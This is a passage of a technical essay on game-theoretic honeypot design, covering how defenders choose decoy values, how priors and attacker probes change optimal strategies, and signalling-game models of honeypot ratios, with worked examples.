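With more than one real system, the defender has no simple equivalent of copying. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example, where the real systems are worth 4 and 3, knows only that they have two different values chosen from 3, 4 and 5. The possible pairs are 4 and 3, 5 and 3, and 5 and 4, each with probability 1/3. The defender again has one honeypot, which can look worth 3, 4 or 5.

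Any of these defenders can produce the display 5, 4, 3 by adding the missing value. Every other display gives the real pair away. The optimal strategy is this:

| Real systems | Best loss if the attacker knows them | What the defender should add | Expected loss when both sides play optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 3 | a 5, always | 1.78 |
| 5 and 3 | 3 | a 4 with probability 0.74, otherwise a second 5 | 3 |
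| 5 and 4 | 4 | a 3 with probability 0.30, otherwise a second 5 | 4 |
| Average | 3.33 | | 2.93 |

The honeypot that looks worth 5 was useless when the attacker knew the real values, but it is now the best disguise for the network whose real systems are worth 4 and 3, because other companies really do have a system worth 5. When the attacker sees 5, 4, 3, each system is fake with the same probability as in the three-system game, and attacking any of them again gains the attacker 2.553 on average. The defender no longer has to move any real servers to achieve this.

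Only the company with the least valuable systems benefits. The other two sometimes join in, which keeps the display ambiguous, but their expected losses are no lower than if the attacker knew their networks.

In this game, the best strategy depends on the prior, whereas copying was best for every prior in the earlier game. Suppose the real pair is 5 and 4 with probability 0.6, and each of the other two pairs has probability 0.2. A defender who still follows the table loses 3.48 on average to an attacker who knows these probabilities. The best strategy for this prior adds a 3 to the 5 and 4 only a tenth of the time, and loses 3.36. Following the table therefore increases the loss by less than 4%.

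### Which assumptions favour the attacker

Píbil and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how many honeypots there are, and describe this as a worst case. Since the attacker can count the systems displayed, the attacker would then know how many are real.

The defender can safely assume the best-informed attacker, because an attacker can always ignore what it knows. Against any fixed defender strategy, the best-informed attacker therefore causes at least as much loss as a less informed one. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* states the general result that each player in such a game gains from knowing more.

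The rule covers information that reaches only one player. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, give an example with two equally likely payoff tables. The player who wants a high payoff averages 1/3 if neither player knows which table applies, 1/2 if only she knows, and 1/4 if both know. Information that reaches both players can therefore hurt one of them. In the honeypot game, the defender knows the real systems, so a leak about them informs only the attacker and can never help the defender.

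An attacker with no prior can gain a lot from knowing the number of honeypots, *k*. Píbil and colleagues prove that such an attacker can choose a set of systems, attack one of them at random, and guarantee the average payoff that would result if the *k* most valuable systems in the set were fake. If the displayed values are 5, 4 and 3 and there is one honeypot, attacking one of the three at random guarantees (4 + 3)/3 = 2.33. If two of the three might be fake, the guarantee falls to 1. It is therefore safe for a defender to assume that the attacker knows *k*, but doing so may give up a real advantage if the attacker does not.

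The shared prior combines two assumptions, and only one is a worst case: that the attacker knows the true probabilities. As before, this assumption is safe because the defender's expected loss stays at or below the value of the game even if the attacker's beliefs are wrong.

It is not safe to assume that the defender knows the true probabilities, as the loss of 1.35 showed, but the extra loss from a wrong prior is bounded. In every configuration the defender loses between 0 and the highest value in *D*. So if the defender's strategy is fixed and the true prior differs from the assumed one by moving a probability *d* from some configurations to others, the expected loss to the best attacker rises by at most *d* times that value. In the one-system game, moving 0.4 of the probability could have raised the loss by at most 0.8, and it raised it by 0.6.

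Einy, Haimanko and Tumendemberel (2012), in *Continuity of the value and optimal strategies when common priors change*, prove that the value of a zero-sum game changes at most in proportion to the change in the prior. This limits how much the defender's best achievable loss could change if both sides learned the new prior. It does not guarantee that a strategy chosen for the old prior will do well under the new one.

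Recent work still usually assumes shared knowledge of the game. In the decoy model of Rahman and colleagues, both sides know the basic game, including the cost of each decoy, and the attacker knows the probabilities with which the defender places decoys but not their actual locations. The model allows for errors only in a later extension. *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier models, including the one by Píbil and colleagues, for ignoring each side's uncertainty in estimating its own payoffs. It uses hypergame theory, which lets each player have a different picture of the game. In a zero-sum game, a defender who only wants a guarantee needs to worry only about their own errors, because misjudging the payoffs loses them the guarantee, while an attacker who misjudges the payoffs cannot do better than one who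 gets them right.

The true prior for a single company is also hard to define. The natural candidate is how often each kind of network occurs among similar companies, but few defenders have that data, and an attacker who has scanned hundreds of such networks may well have better data.

A defender with no usable prior can choose the disguise that works best against an attacker who knows the real systems. If the real systems have values 4 and 3, that means adding a honeypot that looks like a second 4, which caps the expected loss at 3 whatever the attacker believes. Adding a honeypot that looks like a 5 instead lowers the expected loss to 1.78 if the prior is right and both sides play optimally, but raises it to 4 if the attacker has seen an inventory of the network. The assumption that only the defender knows the configuration therefore favours the defender.

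The assumption that honeypots look exactly like real systems of the same tier also favours the defender. Suppose the attacker in the one-system game spots the fake with probability *t* and otherwise learns nothing. A defender who copies the real system then loses its full value with probability *t* and half of it otherwise, for an average loss of 0.75(1 + *t*). The loss is 1.05 if the attacker spots 40% of fakes, and 1.5 if the attacker spots all of them, the same as with no honeypot. Attackers who deliberately test systems get less certain evidence, and they have to choose which systems to test.

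The game also assumes that a system's position on the network doesn't reveal whether it is a honeypot. The defender can make sure this holds, and it fails only if the defender is careless, for example by giving the honeypots the last addresses in the range or names that follow a different pattern from the rest.

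## Solving the game and choosing honeypot designs

The one-system game is small enough to solve by hand, but two real systems already call for a computer. Píbil and colleagues give one linear program for the defender and another for the attacker. The defender's main unknowns are the numbers *d*(*x*, *y*), one for each configuration *x* and each display *y* that the defender can make from it. Each is the probability that chance draws *x* and the defender then turns it into *y*. The other unknowns are the numbers *v*(*y*), one per display. Each is the attacker's expected gain on seeing *y*, multiplied by the probability that *y* appears. The program is:

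$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & \sum_y v(y)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & v(y)\;\ge\;\sum_x \frac{w\,r_w(x)}{s_w(y)}\,d(x,y) && \text{for every display } y \text{ and every tier } w \text{ in it}\\
& \sum_y d(x,y)\;=\;p(x) && \text{for every configuration } x\\
& d(x,y)\;\ge\;0
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the defender's expected loss, added up over all displays.

The second line describes the attacker's choice. The fraction is the average gain from attacking a tier, as before, with *r* real systems among the *s* that look worth *w*. The sum runs over every configuration that could produce the display, because the attacker cannot tell these configurations apart. Each tier has one such inequality, so *v*(*y*) is at least the gain from the best target, and minimizing makes the two equal.

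The third line keeps the defender from altering the prior, so the defender can only divide each configuration's probability among the displays that configuration can lead to. Dividing *d*(*x*, *y*) by *p*(*x*) gives the probability with which the owner of network *x* should choose the honeypots that produce *y*.

For the one-system example, write *d* with the real value below and the display above:

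$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & v_{11}+v_{12}+v_{22}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & v_{11}\ge \tfrac12\, d_1^{11}, && v_{22}\ge d_2^{22}\\
& v_{12}\ge d_1^{12}, && v_{12}\ge 2\,d_2^{12}\\
& d_1^{11}+d_1^{12}=\tfrac12, && d_2^{12}+d_2^{22}=\tfrac12
\end{aligned}
$$

with no *d* below zero. The two inequalities for *v*₁₂ are the attacker's two options on the mixed display. Copying the real system puts the full 1/2 on the displays 1, 1 and 2, 2, which makes *v*₁₁ = 1/4, *v*₂₂ = 1/2 and the total 0.75, as before.

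The attacker's program mirrors the defender's. It sets the attack probabilities for each display to maximize the average gain, assuming the defender answers each configuration with the least damaging display. In the example, the attacker's only real decision is how often to attack the 1 on a mixed display, and the unique optimal answer is half the time.

The defender, by contrast, has infinitely many optimal strategies here. The standard simplex method stops at a corner of the set of solutions. The two optimal corners in this game are copying and the strategy that lost 1.35 when the prior was wrong, and the solver's output does not distinguish them. A defender can choose between them by solving a second linear program that holds the expected loss at 0.75 and minimizes the loss under another plausible prior. If that prior gives a 90% chance that the real system is worth 2, the second program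 selects copying.

Building costs enter as an extra term in the first line. The attacker cannot change what the defender has already spent, so the attacker's best choices stay the same, and the guarantee now covers losses plus costs. In the example, copying remains optimal unless imitating a 2 costs at least 1 more than imitating a 1, in the same units as the values.

### Targets that no attacker should choose

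Píbil and colleagues shrink the program by finding choices that a rational player never needs. They start from the guaranteed payoff of an attacker who picks at random within a set of systems. For a display *y*, the best such guarantee is *m*(*y*):

$$m(y)\;=\;\max_{S}\;\frac{\text{sum of the values in } S\;-\;\text{sum of the } k \text{ largest values in } S}{\text{number of systems in } S}$$

For the display 5, 4, 3 with one honeypot, *m* is the 7/3 (2.33) found earlier, since smaller sets guarantee less.

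An optimal attacker never attacks a system worth less than *m*(*y*), because switching to the random pick would yield more. The attacker can guarantee more than the random pick does by attacking each system with probability inversely proportional to its value. For this display, that guarantee is 2.553, the figure from the three-system game. For any set of systems, the formula for guards and targets gives this guarantee, with honeypots in place of guards. *Game Theoretic Honeypot Deployment in Smart Grid* (Diamantoulakis, Dalamagkas and colleagues, 2020) reports that Bilinski and co-workers found the same inverse relation between a host's value and its chance of being attacked.

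The better guarantee also rules out more targets. If a fourth system that looks worth 2.5 is added to the display, *m* rises only to 2.375, so the new system remains a possible target. But an attacker who ignores it can still guarantee 2.553, so attacking it is a mistake.

Píbil and colleagues go on to conclude that a defender with real systems *x* need not consider honeypots worth less than *m*(*x*), since nobody would attack them. This is true of honeypots as targets, but it overlooks their use as camouflage. Suppose there are three possible networks and one honeypot:

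| Real systems | Probability | Best loss if the attacker recognises the network | Honeypot that produces the display 5, 4, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.1 | 4 | a 2 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 0.4 | 3 | a 4 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 3 | a 5 |

For the first network *m* is 7/3, so the rule excludes a honeypot worth 2. The best remaining choice is a second 5, which lets the attacker identify the network and take the 4. If the defender adds the 2 instead and the other two networks also produce 5, 4, 3, 2, the attacker gains 2.5 on average from the 5, 2.4 from the 4, 3 from the 3 and 1.8 from the 2. The attacker takes the 3, and the owner of the first network loses 3 instead of 4. The average loss over all three networks falls from 3.1 to 3, even though the added honeypot is never attacked. A solver that applies the rule can therefore report a loss slightly higher than necessary. The rule excludes nothing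 when there are at least as many honeypots as real systems, because *m*(*x*) is then zero.

### How large the program gets

Píbil and colleagues call the size of the program exponential in the number of systems. Their bound counts ordered lists: with four tiers, 10 systems can form 4¹⁰, or about a million, and 50 systems can form about 10³⁰. But the order of the display carries no information. What matters is how many systems look worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that number grows far more slowly. With *s* systems and *t* tiers there are

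$$\binom{s+t-1}{t-1}$$

displays, which is 286 for 10 systems in four tiers and 23,426 for 50. For a fixed number of tiers this is a polynomial in *s*.

The program has more unknowns than displays, since each *d* belongs to a pair of a configuration and a choice of honeypots. With five real systems and five honeypots there are 56 × 56 = 3,136 such pairs, which is trivial for a modern solver. With 45 real systems and five honeypots there are about 970,000, and with 25 of each about 10.7 million. That last program is demanding but could well be solvable, because each unknown appears in at most five constraints. Adding tiers enlarges the program much more than adding systems. Fifty systems in ten tiers have about 12.6 billion displays, so a defender who values every server individually soon has a program too large to solve exactly. For these cases Píbil and colleagues suggest approximate methods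 such as counterfactual regret minimization, which simulates the game many times and gradually shifts probability towards the choices that would have done better.

Grouping works because the systems in a tier are interchangeable. It fails when honeypots sit at particular points in a network. In the zero-sum game that Sayed and colleagues solve, for example, the defender puts honeypots on the links an intruder might use. There are 5.5 million ways to place five honeypots on 60 links, and a program that lists them all grows exponentially with the number of honeypots. Machines also join and leave the network, and the game must be solved again after each change. Sayed and colleagues therefore trained language models on solved games to predict the defender's probabilities directly.

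They tested this on 1,524 changes to networks of 8 to 25 machines with a single honeypot, and measured the extra loss that the best possible attacker could cause. The average was 9 for the linear program, 217 for the best trained model, 480 for placing the honeypot completely at random and 636 for a rule that favours the best-connected links. No model beat random placement without training on solved games. At this size the linear program was also faster, taking 0.1 seconds against 1.3 to 20.5 for the language models. An attacker can learn to avoid the best-connected links, so favouring them did worse than random placement even though the rule sounds sensible.

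Sayed and colleagues expect the models to have a speed advantage as the number of honeypots grows, but their game does not require listing combinations of honeypot locations. Its payoff is a sum of separate gains and losses for the links along the attacker's path, so the defender's expected payoff depends only on the probability that each link carries a honeypot. The game therefore needs only one unknown per link, much as scheduling air marshals needed only one probability per flight. The number of paths open to the attacker still grows quickly with network size.

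### What the optimal designs looked like in 2012

Píbil and colleagues solved their game for five real systems, four tiers worth 1 to 4, and between zero and five honeypots. They used two priors. Under the uniform prior, each real system is equally likely to belong to any tier. The Yule-Simon prior makes valuable systems rare, with probabilities of 62.5%, 20.8%, 10.4% and 6.3% for tiers 1 to 4.

Three defenders each faced an attacker who knew their strategy and responded as well as possible. One played the optimal strategy, one disguised honeypots at random, and one always gave them the highest value. The optimal defender's loss kept falling as honeypots were added. The random defender improved only a little, and the defender who always chose the highest value gained almost nothing from any honeypot after the first.

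Under the uniform prior, a defender who makes every honeypot look worth 4 reveals the real network, because the attacker can subtract the number of honeypots from the number of 4s on display.

| Honeypots | Expected loss if every honeypot looks worth 4 | Expected gain of an attacker who picks any system at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.73 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.87 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 2.76 | 1.56 |
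| 4 | 2.75 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.74 | 1.25 |

After the first honeypot, the attacker mostly gives up on the 4s and takes the best real system below them, and more fake 4s do not protect that system. The loss from imitating the most valuable system on the network also levels off, at about 2.5. The last column is a lower bound on the loss, because an attacker who picks at random earns that much whatever the honeypots look like. The optimal loss lies between the two columns.

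The optimal mix almost never imitated tier 1. It rarely imitated tier 2 when there were few honeypots, but did so more often as their number grew, while the share that imitated the top tier fell. This is because each tier becomes worth protecting once the tiers above it are no longer the best targets. Suppose the attacker knows that the real systems have values 4, 3 and 2. The first honeypot should imitate the 4, which cuts the loss from 4 to 3, and the second should imitate the 3, which cuts it to 2. To get below 2, the defender needs two more honeypots, one imitating the 4 and one imitating the 2, which together cut the loss to 1.5.

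The Yule-Simon prior gave lower losses (with no honeypots, 2.78 instead of 3.73) and a mix that leaned further towards the lower tiers, which are more common under that prior. Otherwise the results were very similar. Píbil and colleagues concluded that the choice of prior did not matter much, but they compared only two priors on one size of network, which is weak evidence for that conclusion.

An attacker who always went for the highest value did exactly as well against the optimal defender as one who played optimally. As in the two-server game, then, the optimal defender does not benefit from facing a naive attacker, and an operator who expects mostly crude, automated attacks would do better to imitate the most valuable systems.

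Píbil and colleagues also noticed that the proportions of the tiers stayed fairly stable as honeypots were added, and suggested that administrators could use the same basic ratio throughout. However, the ratio need not be unique. In the one-system game, the share of honeypots that look worth 1 can be anything from 25% to 50% without changing the loss. A more serious problem is that the ratio is an average over many networks, and each owner should depart from it. In the earlier game with two real systems worth 3, 4 or 5, on average 65% of the optimal honeypots looked worth 5, 25% looked worth 4 and 10% looked worth 3. If every owner drew from those proportions regardless of their own network, the average loss would be 3.49. The optimal loss is 2.93, and even a defender who assumes that the attacker knows the whole network loses only 3.33.

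### From a tier to a machine

The program's output is a list of values such as "one 4 and one 3", which someone then has to turn into computers. In their chapter of *Cyber Warfare*, edited by Jajodia, Shakarian and colleagues (2015), Kiekintveld, Lisý and Píbil contrast a database server that holds valuable military information with a standard laptop. For an ordinary company, the four tiers might look like this:

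| Tier | Real systems in it | What a honeypot of this tier would show |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Customer or payroll database | A database service, tables of invented customers with recent changes, administrator accounts, signs of nightly backups |
| 3 | Mail or file server | Mail and file-sharing services, folders for invented staff, documents with plausible dates |
| 2 | Internal web application | A login page, a handful of users, the same web software as its neighbours |
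| 1 | Desktop computer | The company's usual operating system, a few personal files, little else |

A power company would need a different list. Diamantoulakis and colleagues suggest honeypots that imitate programmable controllers and sensors in power plants, remote terminal units in substations, and smart meters in the network that collects data on customers' electricity use. A fake substation controller would belong in a much higher tier than a fake household meter.

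The model assumes that a honeypot looks like the real machines in its tier on this particular network, which is harder than looking like a generic database. *An Attack-Driven Incident Response and Defense System (ADIRDS)* (2025) lists mismatches that reveal honeypots: a virtual machine among physical servers, Windows 7 where the customer uses Windows 10, network packets with settings typical of another platform, account names that break the company's convention, and more open services than any working server would have. Many database honeypots also hold obviously fake data. Exposing extra weaknesses to attract intruders therefore makes a honeypot easier to spot, unless the real machines share them.

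Ready-made honeypot programs cover only part of the range of designs. *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023) names four well-known ones: Kippo imitates remote login, Honeyd open network ports, Glastopf web applications and Conpot industrial control systems. Each imitates a service, but a tier 4 machine also has to offer believable data. The cheapest honeypots therefore suit the lower tiers, which the optimal mix uses least when there are few honeypots.

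For a related game, Kiekintveld and colleagues propose copying an existing machine and obscuring its sensitive data. A copy is cheaper than a newly configured honeypot and more convincing. If an intruder breaks into the copy by an unknown method, the defender knows that the original has the same flaw and can check whether anyone has already exploited it. But a copy can only have the same value as a machine already on the network. The company whose real systems were worth 4 and 3 did best with a honeypot worth 5, and it has no machine of that value to copy.

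Honeypots in the same tier should differ from each other about as much as the real machines do. *Honeypot Deception Tactics* notes that deception works better when it is varied and surprising, and so recommends a large set of tricks. The linear program randomizes only over tiers, so it doesn't determine how to vary the honeypots within one.

### Choosing how elaborate a honeypot to build

The honeypots in the 2012 game are all elaborate enough to pass for real. Boumkheld, Panda and colleagues, in *Honeypot Type Selection Games for Smart Grid Networks*, let the defender choose the type instead. A defender adding one system to a network of electricity meters installs a low-interaction honeypot, a high-interaction honeypot or a real system, and the attacker, who cannot see which, attacks or holds off. The payoffs are:

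| Defender installs | Defender, if attacked | Attacker, if attacking | Defender, if not attacked | Attacker, if holding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either honeypot | (*b* − *c*)*a* | −*la* | −*c*(1 − *a*) | 0 |
| Real system | −*dp* | *gp* | 0 | 0 |

Here *a* is the chance that the honeypot passes for real, *b* the defender's benefit from an attack on it, *c* its running cost and *l* the attacker's loss. All four are larger for the high-interaction type. For the real system, *d* is the defender's loss, *g* the attacker's gain and *p* the chance that the attacker recognises it as real. The game is not zero-sum, because a honeypot that nobody attacks costs the defender money and gives the attacker nothing. Strangely, one term makes a perfectly convincing honeypot (*a* = 1) free to run until someone attacks it.

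Boumkheld and colleagues list solutions in which the defender always installs a honeypot and the attacker attacks, believing that the system is probably real. That belief cannot hold in equilibrium, since an attacker who knows the defender's strategy would know that the system is fake. The equilibrium is a mixture. With one type of honeypot, the defender installs a real system with probability

$$\frac{a\,l}{p\,g+a\,l}$$

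which Boumkheld and colleagues derive as the belief at which the attacker starts to attack. If *a* = 0.5, *l* = 1, *p* = 0.8 and *g* = 5, this is 1/9, and the defender installs a honeypot eight times out of nine. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *d* = 5, the attacker attacks one time in ten. In their simulations, the defender's payoff improved by up to 113% over choosing types at random, but those gains depend on the faulty solutions.

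The advice to install honeypots comes up so often partly because the defender gets nothing for a real system that does its job. The game of Diamantoulakis and colleagues, also about electricity networks, corrects this. Its defender may disconnect real devices for part of the time and replace them with honeypots, but incurs a penalty proportional to the square of the number disconnected. Taking a second device offline thus adds three times as much to the penalty as taking the first. The defender also gains from each attack on a honeypot, loses from each attack on a real device and incurs a penalty for each address in use, while the attacker incurs one for each attack. This game isn't zero-sum either. All its devices have the same value, so its solution determines how many honeypots to run but not what each one should imitate.

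## Attackers who test whether a system is real

All the designs above depend on honeypots that look exactly like the real systems in their tier, so attackers have good reason to test them. In the earliest game models of such tests, the defender controls the answers, so a sensible attacker in Garg and Grosu's game ignores the test. Carroll and Grosu also let the attacker test a system before deciding whether to attack it. *An Attacker-Defender Game for Honeynets* limits the defender slightly more, with a fixed "lie budget" for answering probes.

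Píbil and colleagues object that it is more realistic to let the defender fool a test only some of the time.

In practice, an attacker's tests depend partly on facts the defender can't change. Clark, Sun and colleagues describe two kinds of test in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Cyber Defense*. In a timing test, the attacker sends messages and measures how long the replies take, since a decoy with little memory and processor time answers slowly. In a fingerprinting test, the attacker looks for places where the decoy departs from the protocol it imitates.

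Both kinds of test can give the wrong answer. Suppose a honeypot takes twice as long to reply as a real server on average, and delays follow an exponential distribution, as Clark and colleagues assume. An attacker who picks the more likely explanation for a single delay recognises a real server 75% of the time and a honeypot 50% of the time. With ten delays, these figures rise to 88% and 84%. But each message takes the attacker time, and speeding up the honeypot takes capacity from the real server, so Clark and colleagues model a game in which the attacker chooses how many messages to send and the defender chooses the honeypot's speed.

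### One noisy probe

In the extended game of Píbil and colleagues, the attacker can run a limited number of probes before attacking. Both players know the probes' error rates. In the experiments, a probe correctly identifies a real system with probability 0.9 and a honeypot with probability 0.7.

Suppose two systems look worth 4 and one of them is fake. Without a probe, the attacker gains 2 on average. With one probe, the attacker tests either system and updates the belief that it is real, which starts at 0.5, by Bayes' rule:

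$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{reads real})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.3\times0.5}=0.75$$

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{reads fake})=\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.7\times0.5}=0.125$$

| Reading | How often it occurs | Best attack | Chance that the target is real | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.6 | the probed system | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Fake | 0.4 | the other system | 0.875 | 3.5 |

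The average gain is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 3.2, so one unreliable test lets the attacker recover 60% of what the honeypot had saved the defender.

The same arithmetic applies to one real system hidden among *k* perfect copies. The attacker probes one system at random, attacks it if it tests as real, and otherwise attacks one of the others at random. This strategy hits the real system with probability (0.9 + 0.7)/(*k* + 1), compared with 1/(*k* + 1) for a blind guess. However many honeypots there are, the probe multiplies the attacker's gain by 1.6, which is the sum of its two accuracies. The accuracies of a useless test sum to 1, so it is no better than a blind guess.

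In the earlier game with one real system worth 1 or 2, the defender's expected loss therefore rises from 0.75 to 1.2. Copying the real system is still optimal for the defender, because the attacker can use this plan against any disguise. Adding a second honeypot lowers the loss to 0.8, and adding a third lowers it to 0.6.

Further probes help less. With two systems worth 4, the attacker gains 3.44 with two probes and 3.61 with three. Probing each system once is no better than a single probe, because the second result either confirms the first or leaves the attacker at even odds. Retesting a system that first appeared real is better.

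But these gains rely on Píbil and colleagues' assumption that repeated probes of the same system give independent results. That is reasonable for timing, where delays vary from one message to the next, but wrong for a honeypot that answers a particular command incorrectly, because it will give the same wrong answer every time. An attacker with only that test gains 3.2 however often they repeat it, and needs a different kind of test to do better.

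The update formula that Píbil and colleagues print for several probes appears to contain a mistake. For an arrangement in which the probed system is a honeypot, it uses one minus the arrangement's prior probability where Bayes' rule requires the prior probability itself. With two systems, the error has no effect on the first probe because both arrangements start at 0.5. If a second probe also indicates that the same system is real, the correct probabilities for the two arrangements are 0.9 and 0.1, but the printed formula gives 0.9 and 0.3, which sum to more than 1. This may be a misprint, and the experiments may have used the correct rule.

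### Three probes and a preference for the top tier

Píbil and colleagues solved the extended game for the same small network as before and gave the attacker three probes. The optimal defender's loss fell almost in a straight line as the number of honeypots grew, while without probes it fell less evenly. Extra honeypots therefore remain useful against an attacker who tests systems.

The optimal mix also leaned further towards tier 4. Píbil and colleagues suggest that this is because a "real" reading makes the attacker confident, so valuable systems need more protection. They offer this as speculation, but the earlier game with systems worth 5, 4 and 3, in which the defender secretly fakes one of the three, shows how it can happen. Give the attacker one probe with the same error rates:

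| Defender's mix | Fake the 5 | Fake the 4 | Fake the 3 | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal without probes | 0.489 | 0.362 | 0.149 | 3.73 |
| Optimal with one probe | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0 | 3.56 |

Against the old mix, the attacker probes the system worth 5, attacks it if the probe indicates that it is real, and otherwise attacks the system worth 4. The defender does better by never faking the system worth 3. An attacker who can expect 3.56 has no reason to attack a system worth 3, even one that is certainly real, so a fake there protects nothing. Probes raise the attacker's expected payoff, which reduces the number of tiers worth protecting.

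The ranking of simple defender strategies also reversed. Disguising honeypots at random did better than always imitating the highest value when attackers had no probes, but worse when they had three.

Píbil and colleagues tested an attacker who ignored the defender's strategy, always probed the system with the highest expected value, and then attacked the best remaining one. This attacker did reasonably well compared with the optimal one, while an attacker who probed and attacked at random did much worse.

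The results cover only one pair of error rates, and 0.7 is a high detection rate. The AI agents in the *Honeyval* tests usually fell well short of it. If the detection rate were 0.4 and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, a single probe would multiply the attacker's gain by 1.3 instead of 1.6. Probing is also safe in the model, although in practice probing a honeypot can reveal the intruder. The linear program grows exponentially with the number of probes, so the game quickly becomes harder to solve.

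### Altering the real systems as well

The benefit of a single probe depends on the sum of its chance of identifying a honeypot as fake and its chance of identifying a real system as real. The defender can lower the first by making honeypots more convincing, or the second by making real systems look more like honeypots. The two methods are equally effective if they lower the sum by the same amount. For example, a timing test that detects virtual machines cannot distinguish honeypots from real servers if both run on virtual machines.

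Miah, Gutierrez and colleagues (2020), in *Concealing Cyber-Decoys using Two-Sided Feature Deception Games*, call this two-sided deception. Miah, Aggarwal and colleagues develop the model in a chapter of *Cyber Deception*, edited by Bao, Tambe and Wang (2023). Each system has several visible features, each present or absent with probabilities that differ between real systems and honeypots. The defender sees every system's features and may pay to change one feature of one system. The attacker then sees all the systems and attacks one, gaining its value if it is real or incurring a penalty if it is a honeypot. Because the defender pays for changes, the game is not quite zero-sum.

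Suppose there is one real system and one honeypot, with a single feature that 90% of real systems and 30% of honeypots have. An attacker who looks at both systems learns as much as from one of the probes above and picks the real system 80% of the time. The chapter's smallest example uses a value of 10 for the real system, a penalty of 5 for hitting the honeypot, and costs of 3 to alter the real system and 1 to alter the honeypot.

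| Defender's plan | Attacker's expected gain | Average cost of changes | Defender's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Alter the honeypot whenever the two differ | 2.5 | 0.66 | 3.16 |
| Alter the real system whenever the two differ | 2.5 | 1.98 | 4.48 |

Altering the honeypot costs less here, so the option to alter the real system as well adds no benefit. But if the honeypot cannot be altered, altering the real system removes more than a third of the loss.

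The chapter's experiments, mostly with two features, follow the same pattern. Two-sided deception was only slightly better than altering honeypots alone when the costs of altering real systems and honeypots were similar. Its advantage grew as the cost of changing a feature differed more between the two kinds of system. The advantage was largest when the defender could not change one feature on real systems and could not change a different feature on honeypots. Neither method helped much when the defender could not change the same feature on either kind, and real systems and honeypots differed widely in that feature.

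In the experiments, against attackers who take appearances at face value, two-sided deception helped most when real systems and honeypots already looked alike, whereas against rational attackers it helped most when the two looked very different.

These games are small, and the method of solving them does not scale well. The model also limits the defender to one change, so adding features leaves more differences that the defender can't hide. In practice, the main obstacle is probably that changing a real system can inconvenience its users.

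### When the attacker can walk away

In the game of Píbil and colleagues, the attacker always attacks something because hitting a honeypot carries no penalty. If there is a penalty, an attacker who suspects too many fakes may leave, so the defender must also decide what proportion of the systems should be honeypots.

Signalling games are a common way to model this. The defender (the sender) knows whether a system is a honeypot and chooses how to present it, which is the message. The attacker (the receiver) sees only the message, updates a belief about whether the system is real, and decides whether to attack.

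*Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) adapts Carroll and Grosu's game. The attacker gains 15 from attacking a real system, loses 22 from attacking a honeypot, and gets nothing from withdrawing. The defender can label any system as real or as a honeypot, truthfully or not. Since the defender wants the attacker to guess wrong, always labeling truthfully can't be an equilibrium. In the equilibria Pawlick and Zhu find, the defender gives every system the same label and the attacker ignores it.

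The attacker then decides based only on the proportion of honeypots. Attacking is worthwhile as long as 15 times the share of real systems exceeds 22 times the share of honeypots, or up to about 40.5% honeypots. The defender gains 5 when an attacker hits a honeypot, gains 1 when a real system is left alone, and loses 10 when an attacker takes a real system. With 40% honeypots, the attacker attacks everything and the defender averages −4 per system. With 41%, the attacker withdraws and the defender averages about 0.6.

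Now give the attacker a detector that flags 90% of false labels and also 30% of honest ones. One might expect this to hurt the defender, but Pawlick and Zhu report that the defender can sometimes gain from it. Their payoffs give an example with 30% honeypots, using the mixed equilibrium that Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) derive in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*:

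| Attacker's ability to detect false labels | Real systems attacked | Honeypots attacked | Defender's average | Attacker's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | −5.5 | 3.9 |
| Flags 90% of false labels and 30% of honest ones | 75% | 25% | −4.7 | 6.2 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | −7.0 | 10.5 |

An attacker without a detector attacks everything, but one with an imperfect detector sometimes leaves a real system alone, which helps the defender more than the missed captures hurt. Both sides gain, which couldn't happen in a zero-sum game, where a better detector can never help the defender.

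Pawlick and colleagues also find that the type of error a detector makes affects how honestly the defender labels systems. When the attacker's stakes in real systems and honeypots are equal, a detector that catches most lies but raises many false alarms leads the defender to label at least half the systems honestly. A detector that raises few false alarms but misses many lies has the opposite effect. The probe in the 2012 experiments was of this second type. It missed 30% of honeypots but wrongly flagged only 10% of real systems. Their numerical results suggest that, for a given overall quality, attackers do best with a detector that makes both errors equally often.

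### How many honeypots

*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* uses a signalling game to calculate the best proportion of honeypots. The signal is how active a system looks. A real system's activity is fixed by the work it does, but the defender can spend resources to make a honeypot look active. Active real systems are worth more, so activity works much like a tier.

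In the paper's worked example, an attack on a real system costs the defender 40 if the system is active and 20 if it is quiet. An attack on a honeypot gains the defender 100 if the honeypot is active and 10 if it is quiet. The attacker's payoffs are the reverse, minus a cost of 10 per attack. A honeypot costs 5 to run and another 80 to make active. Because each side pays costs that the other does not receive, the game isn't strictly zero-sum.

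If half the real systems are active, there are three possible patterns of play:

| Honeypots as a share of all systems | What honeypots do | Active systems attacked | Quiet systems attacked | Lowest average loss per real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | All look active | 100% | 100% | 28.0 |
| 12% to 28% | Some look active | 90% | 100% | 26.1 |
| Above 28% | Some look active | 80% | 0% | 17.9 |

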